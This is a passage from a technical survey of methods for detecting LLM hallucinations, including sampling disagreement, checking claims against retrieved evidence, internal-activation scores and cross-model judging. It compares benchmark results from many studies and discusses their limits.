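It averages this over the layers and adds a second measure of how much the most important tokens change from one layer to the next. Low values indicate an error, whereas with semantic dispersion, disagreement indicates one. The paper's explanation is that a faithful answer develops varied content while a hallucinated one stays uniform.

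With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the two measures had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. On TheoremQA, with a version of Qwen-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the combined score reached 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the best of seven alternatives. On the multiple-choice test MMLU with Llama-2-7B, it reached 0.60, below an earlier method's 0.62. The alternatives did not include semantic entropy, so these results do not show whether sampling is worth the extra computation.

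SIVR (Sequential Internal Variance Representation) makes fewer assumptions about which patterns accompany errors, because it learns them from labelled examples. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute how much each token's hidden state varies across layers and train a classifier on the whole sequence of values. They report that it outperforms strong alternatives and transfers better to new data without a large training set.

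### One method, several benchmarks

Most of the later studies use semantic entropy as the baseline, so its results can be compared across them. All the following AUROCs are for TriviaQA.

| Study | Model | Semantic entropy | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues | Falcon-40B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.80 |
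| Li, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Ma and colleagues | ERNIE-21B-A3B | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Tong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Tong and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 0.65 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.82 with Qwen3-14B in one study and 0.66 in another, a difference larger than the improvement in seven of the nine rows. Wang and colleagues had the model write a reasoning trace before each answer and drew five samples, while Tong and colleagues showed it example answers and drew eight samples per phrasing. The studies also differ in how they implement clustering and judge correctness, and relabelling the answers can change a detector's score considerably.

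The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. RACE beats semantic entropy by 0.24 with Qwen3-14B, but it beats SINdex, which uses the same sampled answers, by only 0.03. Such a benchmark can show that one score ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than another did, for a given model, set of questions and labelling rule. AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.83 from different studies therefore do not establish which method is better.

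An average AUROC does not show which errors a detector missed. Ma and colleagues had to separately score the questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster to show that many errors came with no disagreement. Two detectors with the same AUROC may catch the same wrong answers or entirely different ones, and finding out requires comparing their scores on each answer.

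## Benchmark experiments on agreement with retrieved evidence

Falcon-40B-Instruct named Charles Dickens in every answer it gave about who created Sergeant Cuff, so comparing the answers with each other could not expose the error. Comparing one of them with an encyclopedia page on *The Moonstone*, which names Wilkie Collins as the author, would expose it. A correct and relevant text can reveal a consistent error in this way.

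Most experiments on agreement with evidence count a claim as a hallucination if the supplied text does not support it, even if the claim is true. Many of them use the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, whose web page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, describes the test as whether a context logically supports a statement. Many of the answers tested come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt.

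### From an answer to a score

The usual procedure is to split the answer into claims, find passages for each claim, score each claim-passage pair, and combine the scores.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small trained checker and the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, illustrates why splitting sentences into claims might matter. In one example, a summary sentence states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control and that experts disagree. The sentence contains four claims, two about the airlines and two about the experts. In the source interview, the expert accepts the excuse for weather and rejects it only for labour, so the claim that experts disagree about weather is unsupported. A check of the whole sentence can easily miss this error. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a unit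 smaller than a claim and checks named entities.

Splitting a text into individual claims requires more comparisons. Biographies of 110 to 150 words, scored with a 2023 method called FActScore, contain 26 to 41 claims each, so checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. It is less certain that splitting improves accuracy. *MiniCheck* tested eight checkers with and without splitting. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% but lowered that of the paper's own best checker from 74.7% to 73.3%.

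Splitting may help more with longer texts. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their commercial system, which checks a text in parts. The system reached 76.5% on news summaries of several sentences, while one of its component models reached 67.1% when judging each summary whole. The test included only 57 unsupported summaries.

A claim such as "He won it twice" can also lose its meaning when separated from its context. *MiniCheck* had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven datasets so that each made sense alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but did not improve the average accuracy of any checker.

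The second step can miss the relevant passage. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) combines keyword search with a search by embedding similarity and keeps the 24 best Wikipedia paragraphs. On FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, these paragraphs included 83% of the evidence annotators had identified. On HoVer, where a claim may depend on several pages, the search found only 53% of the needed documents.

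For the third step, a checker can use an NLI model, a smaller model trained for the purpose, or a general language model with a prompt. Embedding similarity is a poor substitute because contradictory sentences, such as "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital", can share most of their words and their topic. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested embedding similarity on 300 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers written from supplied texts. With the threshold set to catch 95% of hallucinations, the method had a false-positive rate of 87.7%.

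The last step combines the scores, first over passages and then over claims. *MiniCheck* counts a claim $c$ as supported if any of its documents $D_j$ supports it:

$$\mathrm{supported}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

where $M$ is 1 for support and 0 otherwise. More passages therefore mean more chances of a mistaken match. If a checker wrongly finds support in 2% of irrelevant passages, and its errors are independent, 24 such passages will produce at least one false match 38% of the time. Requiring every claim in an answer to pass creates the opposite problem. With a 5% false-positive rate per claim and independent errors, an answer containing 20 supported claims has a 64% chance of being flagged. Reporting the share of supported claims avoids this but, like any average, can hide a single serious error.

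### A worked score

The system that Dixit and Pandey describe starts from a single claim. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters writes 16 candidate verdicts, each consisting of "True", "False" or "Uncertain" with a reason and citations. An NLI model then compares the claim with the passages that the Llama model saw, and the system computes a score for each candidate $z$:

$$\begin{aligned} s_{\mathrm{ver}}(z) = {} & 0.6\,s_{\mathrm{ent}} + 0.2\,s_{\mathrm{cov}} - 0.3\,\max(0,\, s_{\mathrm{contr}} - s_{\mathrm{ent}}) \\ & + 0.1\,s_{\mathrm{cons}} + 0.1\,s_{\mathrm{align}} - 0.1\,(1 - s_{\mathrm{cit}}) \end{aligned}$$

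The score ranges from −0.4 to 1. The strongest single passage has the most influence, with a weight of 0.6. The table defines each term and gives invented inputs for two claims. The passages support "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and contradict "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The candidate verdicts, "True" for the first claim and "False" for the second, are both correct.

| Term | Meaning | Canberra | Sydney |
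|---|---|---|---|
| $s_{\mathrm{ent}}$ | Highest entailment probability in any passage | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| $s_{\mathrm{cov}}$ | Average of the six highest entailment probabilities | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| $s_{\mathrm{contr}}$ | Highest contradiction probability in any passage | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| $s_{\mathrm{cons}}$ | Agreement between the verdict and the NLI result (0, 0.5 or 1) | 1 | 1 |
| $s_{\mathrm{align}}$ | Overlap between the cited passages and those with the highest entailment | 1 | 0.5 |
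| $s_{\mathrm{cit}}$ | Overlap of words and numbers between claim and passage | 0.9 | 0.8 |

For Canberra, the score is 0.57 + 0.12 − 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.88. For Sydney, it is 0.03 + 0.004 − 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = −0.11. Canberra scores higher, which is correct for a measure of whether the evidence supports the claim.

The system also uses the score to decide whether to return a verdict. It changes the verdict to "Uncertain" if the score is below 0.55 or a separate confidence estimate is below 0.60. Under the printed formula, the correct verdict on Sydney would never reach the user, because entailment is near zero and the other terms can add at most 0.2.

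The reported results cannot come from this rule. On FEVER, the system's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts) is 0.86, but a system that almost never returned "False" could hardly score above 0.67. The paper's pseudocode passes the verdict to the NLI model along with the claim, so the actual program may test whether the passages support the verdict.

Accuracy on FEVER was 84.7%, compared with 74.5% when the same model used the same search but wrote only one verdict. A majority vote over 16 verdicts gave 78.1%, and choosing among them with the NLI score gave 80.3%. These figures may be unreliable, because Dixit and Pandey report two different accuracies for another dataset, VitaminC (99.8% and 97.5%), and label several appendix tables as placeholder values.

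### From FEVER to MiniCheck

FEVER (Thorne et al., 2018) contains 185,445 claims, each labelled by whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or lacks enough information to decide. SummaC (Laban et al., 2022) adapts natural language inference (NLI) models to summaries by comparing the sentences of a summary with those of its source. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits generated biographies into short claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports.

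*MiniCheck* replaced the general NLI model with one trained on harder examples. For each fact in a human-written claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined. It then wrote a document that contains all these sentences and supports the claim, and other documents that each leave out one sentence and usually do not support it. A second method started from real documents and removed their sentences one at a time. *MiniCheck* trained a model with 770 million parameters on the 14,000 examples from both methods and 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset.

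The LLM-AggreFact benchmark, released with MiniCheck, originally combined ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. The small MiniCheck model averaged a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on it, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 67.9% for the better version of SummaC. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the MiniCheck model and $107 with GPT-4.

As of 15 November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, from Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model. That average includes its score of 90.5% on RAGTruth, a dataset the benchmark's maintainers added later. On the original ten datasets, it averaged 78.3%, only three points above GPT-4's result from 2024. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions, it scored 60.4%, compared with 59.2% for GPT-4.

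Small differences on this leaderboard are weak evidence that one system is better than another. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.5% for their own system, with a 95% interval from 78.5% to 80.5%, and the five best published systems are all within one point of each other.

### RAGTruth

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 inputs to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described businesses from structured records and customer reviews, and summarised news articles. Two people independently marked the unsupported words in each answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, and 78.8% of the time on which words were unsupported.

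Of the 17,790 responses, 43% contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 69% for business descriptions and 29% for answers to questions. Models added unsupported information more often than they contradicted the source.

When asked to find hallucinations in part of the RAGTruth dataset, GPT-4-turbo flagged 97.9% of the answers that contained a hallucination, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged actually had one. Its F1 score was 0.63, compared with 0.79 for a Llama-2-13B model trained on the rest of RAGTruth. The Llama model had an advantage because its training data covered the same tasks, answering models and annotation rules as the test data.

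General models have since narrowed that gap. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, used only the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where GPT-4-turbo had scored 0.46. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 with a carefully written prompt, and a trained Mistral-7B scored 0.67. On TRIVIA+, the paper's own dataset, Claude scored higher than Mistral, 0.69 to 0.66.

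Source texts in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's questions. On texts longer than 5,000 characters, Claude's F1 was 0.62 and the trained Mistral's was 0.50, down from 0.72 and 0.70 on medium-length texts. The trained Mistral scored 0.996 on a third dataset, HaluEval, where a model had been instructed to write the errors, so a detector can find errors written on instruction almost perfectly and still do badly on natural ones.

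RAGTruth's answers are also old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote only 123 of the roughly 1,700 hallucinated answers to questions, so results on the question-answering part mainly measure how well a detector finds errors by Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Newer models still add unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson cite rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on a summarisation leaderboard run by the company Vectara in October 2026. Vectara computes those rates with its own automatic checker, so the rates include the checker's mistakes.

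### Small checkers and large judges given the same text

Several companies now sell decision models, which return a probability for each answer in a fixed set instead of writing text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five decision models with the general model GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. Hobbs and Hinson compared two unnamed decision models with an unnamed frontier model on 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact.

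| Data | Checker | Supported text accepted | Unsupported text caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth answers | Perplexity Decider | 96.8% | 68.5% | 82.7% |
| RAGTruth answers | Jev | 85.6% | 79.4% | 82.5% |
| RAGTruth answers | GPT-6 Sol | 71.2% | 94.1% | 82.7% |
| LLM-AggreFact claims | Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| LLM-AggreFact claims | Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
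| LLM-AggreFact claims | Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The balanced accuracies are close, but the large models flag far more answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained a hallucination, then at the RAGTruth rates Perplexity Decider would catch 34 of them and raise 30 false alarms, while GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 and raise 274. Which is better depends on how much worse a missed error is than an unnecessary review. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, which was a risk score of 0.5 for every checker in the table. Lowering it for Perplexity Decider would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

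*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found the same pattern when it compared Jev with the general model GPT-6 Astra on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Both authors work at the company CustomGPT.ai. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, and the 95% interval for the difference extended about five points in each direction. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1%. Checking 1,000 claims cost $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with Astra.

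They also tried sending only Jev's less confident verdicts to Astra. This gave an accuracy of 74.1% for $2.92 per 1,000 claims, but sending the same share of claims at random did about as well. On this sample, then, Jev's confidence didn't help identify which claims needed a second check.

A checker can come close to these results without special training or great size. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6% on the eleven datasets for Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model. Performance varies with the task. In *MuninAI* (2026), the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model reached an AUROC of 0.95 on RAGTruth's question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 on the other two tasks, in a test with just 120 answers across all three. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 pairs of claims and cited sources. No model was best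 at judging both whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

Scores also depend on whether a model checks single claims or whole answers. Cloudflare's Clef scores 87.3% on the RAGTruth part of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, where it checks single claims. It scored 68.2% in the experiment by Liu, Xue and colleagues, where it checked whole answers with a different prompt.

### Whether the model used the text or its memory

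Some white-box detectors use a model's internal computations to judge whether an answer came from the retrieved text or from training. ReDeEP, a 2024 method, relies on a rough distinction within each layer between attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, including the retrieved text, and feed-forward networks, which add much of the knowledge stored during training.

Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, sets out ReDeEP's two scores for each token $n$ of the answer. The context score $E_n^{l,h}$ belongs to attention head $h$ in layer $l$. It takes the retrieved tokens that the head attends to most, averages their hidden states, and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the hidden state of the new token. The memory score $P_n^l$ measures how much the feed-forward network in layer $l$ changes the model's prediction of the next token. ReDeEP adds up the scores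 over selected layers $\mathcal{F}$ and heads $\mathcal{A}$:

$$R_n = \alpha \sum_{l \in \mathcal{F}} P_n^l - \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{A}} E_n^{l,h}$$

The risk of an answer is the average of $R_n$ over all its tokens. In an invented example with two feed-forward layers, one head, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the memory scores are 0.30 and 0.10 and the context score is 0.8. The risk is then 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24. If the context score falls to 0.2, the risk rises to 0.36.

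SEReDeEP keeps this formula but computes the two scores differently, using a semantic entropy probe. The probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a hidden state whether the model's answers would have high semantic entropy. The memory score becomes the change in predicted entropy across the feed-forward network. The context score becomes the gap between the predicted entropy of the current token and the average for the retrieved tokens, divided by their standard deviation.

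Wang compared the two methods by AUROC on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages whose answers GPT-4o labelled.

| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, SEReDeEP | HalluRAG, ReDeEP | HalluRAG, SEReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.707 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.693 | 0.712 |

The gains are at most 0.025. Wang also chose the layers, heads and $\beta$ separately for each model and dataset, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.2 to 1.6. Anyone using the method with a new model would need labelled answers to repeat that tuning.

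Long texts are another obstacle. Chen and colleagues found that ReDeEP's F1 score with Llama-2-7B fell from 0.63 on RAGTruth to 0.54 on TRIVIA+. Depending on the Llama model, 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers had source texts too long for ReDeEP to process.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) detects hallucinations without access to the model that wrote the answer. It runs the text through a different, open-weight model and applies a classifier, trained on labelled examples, to that model's internal states. The method reached an AUROC of 0.83 on RAGTruth, about 0.10 above ReDeEP. Replacing the open-weight model with others, up to eighteen times larger, changed the result by only 0.02.

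Even a perfect measure of an answer's source would not show whether the answer is true. For example, a model that ignores an outdated passage and answers correctly from memory has a high memory score and a low context score, which ReDeEP treats as signs of hallucination.

### Support is not truth

With an outdated source such as the 1920 almanac, even a perfect evidence checker accepts a false answer and flags the true one. The benchmarks reward this behaviour. According to do Rosario and Atef, a true claim counts as unsupported if the document does not entail it. Niu and colleagues likewise label details that the source does not mention as hallucinations, for example when a description adds that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also mark the added details that may be true, so that users can exclude them.

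They defend the strict rule by arguing that models often get such details wrong, and that RAG systems usually instruct them to add nothing without a source. Chen and colleagues make the related argument that an accurate source cannot support a false claim, so a check for support will catch every factual error, though it will also flag some true additions. This argument doesn't hold when the source is wrong.

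*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) warns that the answering model and the judge may agree on a falsehood because both rely on the same confidently worded but mistaken passage. RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact cannot measure how often this happens, because they label answers by whether the supplied document supports them. An answer that is faithful to a wrong passage therefore counts as correct.

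Dixit and Pandey examined by hand 250 errors made by their system, which searches for its own passages. Failed searches were the largest group, and in most of these the search returned a page about something else with a similar name. The system was also more confident in these errors than in any other kind. A verdict can agree closely with the wrong page, and the score doesn't test whether the page is about the right subject.

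They also compared accuracy with retrieved passages and with the documents that annotators had identified:

| Benchmark | Retrieved passages | Annotated documents |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 84.7% | 86.8% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims with citations) | 76.9% | 84.3% |
| HoVer | 61.4% | 73.3% |

The FEVER figures do not support Dixit and Pandey's conclusion that retrieval is the main bottleneck, since perfect retrieval removed only 2 of the 15 percentage points of error. They also balanced their sample of 250 errors across confidence levels and other categories, so the share of each cause may not match its true frequency. The loss from retrieval is much larger on WiCE and HoVer. On FEVER, reordering the results by title and entity to fix the problem of similar names barely changed how much evidence the search found, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.0%.

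When passages conflict, the usual ways of combining scores hide the disagreement. MiniCheck's rule counts a claim as supported if one document supports it, however many others contradict it. The R2VC formula subtracts contradiction only where it exceeds entailment. If one passage entails the Canberra claim with probability 0.95 and another contradicts it with the same probability, the penalty is zero. Only the agreement term could fall, lowering the score from 0.88 to 0.78 at worst, still far above the threshold. *MiniCheck* does not distinguish contradiction from missing support, because contradictions were rare in its benchmark. Hobbs and Hinson's system can weight sources by quality, but they switched that feature off for the LLM-AggreFact test, so the published results do not show whether it helps.

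There is even less evidence about outdated sources. R2VC searches a copy of Wikipedia from around November 2023, so it would check claims about later events against older text. The paper proposes outdated evidence as a category for future error analysis but does not count such cases among the 250 errors.

Missing evidence is easier to handle, because a system can decline to give a verdict. Among R2VC's errors, confidence was lowest when the evidence was insufficient or ambiguous, and many of these cases ended as "Uncertain". This caution also leads to mistakes, since most of the 250 errors were "Uncertain" verdicts on claims that annotators had labelled as supported or refuted.

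Models can also mistake missing information for a negative answer. Some fields in RAGTruth's business records are empty, and several models wrote that the business lacked the corresponding feature. Niu and colleagues count these statements as hallucinations and mark them separately. According to *CORTEX* (2026), HalluRAG tests missing evidence more directly by pairing some questions with irrelevant passages. But *LUMINA* (2025), another detector that compares the use of context and memory, was evaluated only on the questions answerable from the passages.

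## Benchmark experiments on verifier output

When a search finds no relevant text, a detector can still use a rating of the answer, either from the model that wrote it or from a different model. It can also measure how much a second model disagrees with the first, using either the second model's own answers or the probability it assigns to the first model's words.

### A model rates its own answer

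The simplest score is stated confidence, a percentage $c$ that the model outputs when prompted. The risk is $1 - c/100$, so a stated confidence of 80% gives a risk of 0.2. The method is black-box, but if the model replies in steps of ten, many answers get the same score and the detector cannot rank them against each other.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained an extra output on a language model to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. A 52-billion-parameter model trained this way on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new TriviaQA questions but only 0.62 on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The researchers also tried training a model to state how confidently it could answer a question, as a percentage in steps of ten, instead of using the extra output, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

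The same paper introduced P(True), which scores a particular answer. Suppose the model has answered that George Washington was the first US president. A new prompt repeats the question, gives this as the "Proposed Answer", lists the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The score comes from the probabilities of the two options:

$$P(\mathrm{True}) = \frac{p(\mathrm{A})}{p(\mathrm{A}) + p(\mathrm{B})}, \qquad \mathrm{risk} = 1 - P(\mathrm{True})$$

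If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, P(True) is 0.75 and the risk is 0.25. P(True) is a white-box method because it needs these probabilities.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematics problems and programming. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more often correct than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Twenty examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it rated an answer helped with short answers, and less with long ones.

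Self-rating has done worse in later comparisons. In the 2024 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) with sampled alternatives ranked errors less well than semantic entropy. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.486 for P(True) with Mistral-7B on eight datasets, which is no better than chance. A score based on agreement between samples averaged 0.615, and adding stated confidence lowered it to 0.584, though this drop may be noise because the experiments used 100 questions per dataset. Mistral-7B is also a small model, and Kadavath and colleagues found a trend with size which suggests that larger models may rate themselves better.

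### A different model as judge

A second model can be given the same kind of prompt to judge the first model's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, asked the judge "Is the proposed answer correct? Yes or No" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The AUROC averaged 0.52 on MMLU, 0.53 on TriviaQA without supporting passages, and 0.60 on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is uncertain because, with Llama-1B answering and Qwen-7B judging, the paper reports 0.643 in one table and 0.463 in another without explaining the difference.

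Training can turn a model into a specialised judge. As a baseline for their own detector, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *HIVE*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read a question and an answer and decide whether the answer is a hallucination. The risk comes from the judge's logits for the two possible decisions, $z_0$ for "hallucinated" and $z_1$ for "not hallucinated":

$$s = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

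The answers came from two diffusion language models, which start from a masked or noisy text and refine it over many steps. Giving the judge selected hidden states from those steps raised its AUROC by 1.7 to 4.6 points across six combinations of model and dataset. The hidden states therefore contain some information about an answer's correctness that its text does not. The labels came mostly from another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was also given the reference answers, so the trained judge may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

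The judges in both experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results give little indication of how well the large models of 2026 would judge answers.

### Comparing two models' answers

A detector can have a second model answer the question instead of judging the first model's answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) combined this with rephrased questions in *SAC3*. In their example, a model answers that 3691 is not prime because it is divisible by 7 and 13, and it keeps answering "no" when asked again. But it answers "yes" when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one. A second model correctly answers that 3691 is prime.

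SAC3 prompts a language model to decide whether each new question and answer means the same as the original pair, scoring "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. It averages these scores separately for three sets of answers and adds the results:

$$Z = Z_Q + \lambda\,(Z_M + Z_{QM})$$

$Z_Q$ covers the first model's answers to rephrased questions, $Z_M$ the second model's answers to the original question, and $Z_{QM}$ the second model's answers to the rephrased ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the prime-number example gets the maximum score of 3, while resampling the original question gives a risk of 0.

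On two open-ended question sets, SAC3 reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, which are 0.14 and 0.07 above resampling alone. It scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of yes-or-no questions, but one of these sets was unrealistically easy, because a rule that flagged every "no" would have scored perfectly. All its questions were about prime numbers, so the right answer was always "yes", and the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves.

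Semantic entropy and similar measures are computed from a table of entailment scores between pairs of sampled answers. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how well correctness can be predicted from such a table. They trained a graph neural network, which takes pairwise relations as input, on tables from labelled answers and treated its performance on new answers as the ceiling for these measures. With Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B answering questions from TriviaQA and SQuAD, the best existing measure performed almost as well as the network. The ceiling is an estimate, since a different network or more training data might give better predictions.

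A second model adds information that the table lacks. Xue and colleagues sample ten answers from each model and compute two averages. $D_{\mathrm{self}}$ is one minus the mean entailment among the first model's answers, and $D_{\mathrm{cross}}$ is one minus the mean entailment between the two models' answers:

$$S = (1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{self}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{cross}}$$

Suppose the first model always names Sydney as Australia's capital, while the second names Canberra eight times and Sydney twice. With perfect entailment scores, $D_{\mathrm{self}}$ is 0 and $D_{\mathrm{cross}}$ is 0.8, so $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a risk of 0.4. The researchers estimated a new ceiling from both models' answers, and this simple average came close to it.

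### When to call the second model

Running a 70-billion-parameter model to check one of 7 billion adds about ten times the original computation. Xue and colleagues therefore use a rule with three thresholds:

- If $D_{\mathrm{self}}$ is below $t_1$, accept the answer.
- If $D_{\mathrm{self}}$ is above $t^*$, flag it.
- Otherwise, sample the second model and flag the answer unless $D_{\mathrm{cross}}$ is below $t_2$.

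With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Getting 95% of that gain required calling the second model for 72% to 87% of questions, so the reduction in calls was modest. Calling it for 40% to 49% of questions gave 70% of the gain. Setting the thresholds also requires labelled answers.

If $t_1$ is above zero, the rule accepts every perfectly consistent error without a check. In the example above, $D_{\mathrm{self}}$ is 0 and "Sydney" passes. Hamidieh and colleagues dispute the idea that such answers need no further check. They pooled results from ten datasets and five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and looked at the 5% of answers with the least dispersion. Among these, wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than correct ones did. This separation weakened as dispersion rose.

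The two papers are easier to reconcile than this suggests. The procedure allows what Hamidieh and colleagues recommend, because setting $t_1$ to zero makes the rule check the most consistent answers first. It would be a mistake to fix $t_1$ above zero on the assumption that consistent answers are safe.

Their own method needs no such rule, because it always uses all the models. With $\bar{s}_{\mathrm{self}}$ as the average similarity among a model's own answers and $\bar{s}_{\mathrm{cross}}$ as their average similarity to the other models' answers, they define:

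$$U_{\mathrm{within}} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\mathrm{self}}, \qquad U_{\mathrm{between}} = \bar{s}_{\mathrm{self}} - \bar{s}_{\mathrm{cross}}, \qquad U_{\mathrm{total}} = U_{\mathrm{within}} + U_{\mathrm{between}}$$

The self-similarity cancels in the sum, leaving $U_{\mathrm{total}} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\mathrm{cross}}$, so the final score is the average difference from the other models' answers.

Drawing two answers from each of five models takes about as much compute as drawing ten from one. On the pooled data, the total score reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for dispersion within one model. The average gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on CoQA. The CoQA figure is less reliable because each model made only three to seven errors on its 100 questions, compared with at least 29 errors on HotpotQA. The method does worse when a question has many good answers, as in summarisation, because two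 correct answers can then differ.

### Cross-model perplexity

Gorbett and Jana need only one answer from the first model and none from the second. The second model reads the question and answer once, and the score is the perplexity it assigns to the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

This is the ordinary perplexity formula with the second model's probabilities, $p_v$, in place of the first model's. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B generates the claim that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability. If Qwen assigned a one-token answer a probability of 0.02, the score would be 50, compared with 1.25 at a probability of 0.8. Another score, cross-model entropy, measures the second model's uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token the first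 model generated there. Both scores need token probabilities only from the second model, so the first can be a black box.

Cross-model perplexity achieved its best MMLU result, an AUROC of 0.896, with OLMo-7B answering and Qwen-7B checking. For the same pair, semantic entropy scored 0.695, and testing whether the two models gave the same answer scored 0.810. This agreement test did better than cross-model perplexity in 8 of the 13 pairs where the checking model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the answering model. The following table gives averages over such pairs, with no supporting passages for TriviaQA.

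| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) from the second model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with the second model's answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Perplexity's main advantage is that it takes less compute, since agreement requires the second model to write an answer and semantic entropy requires ten samples. On GSM8K, perplexity avoids having the second model work through each problem, but its AUROC is much lower.

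Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation on MMLU between perplexity's AUROC and how much more accurate the checking model was (0.12). They concluded that a different model of similar size is enough for such questions. The difference in accuracy, however, also grows when the answering model is worse. Keeping the answering model fixed gives a clearer picture. These are their MMLU results for answers by Gemma-270M:

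| Checking model | Its accuracy | Cross-model perplexity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
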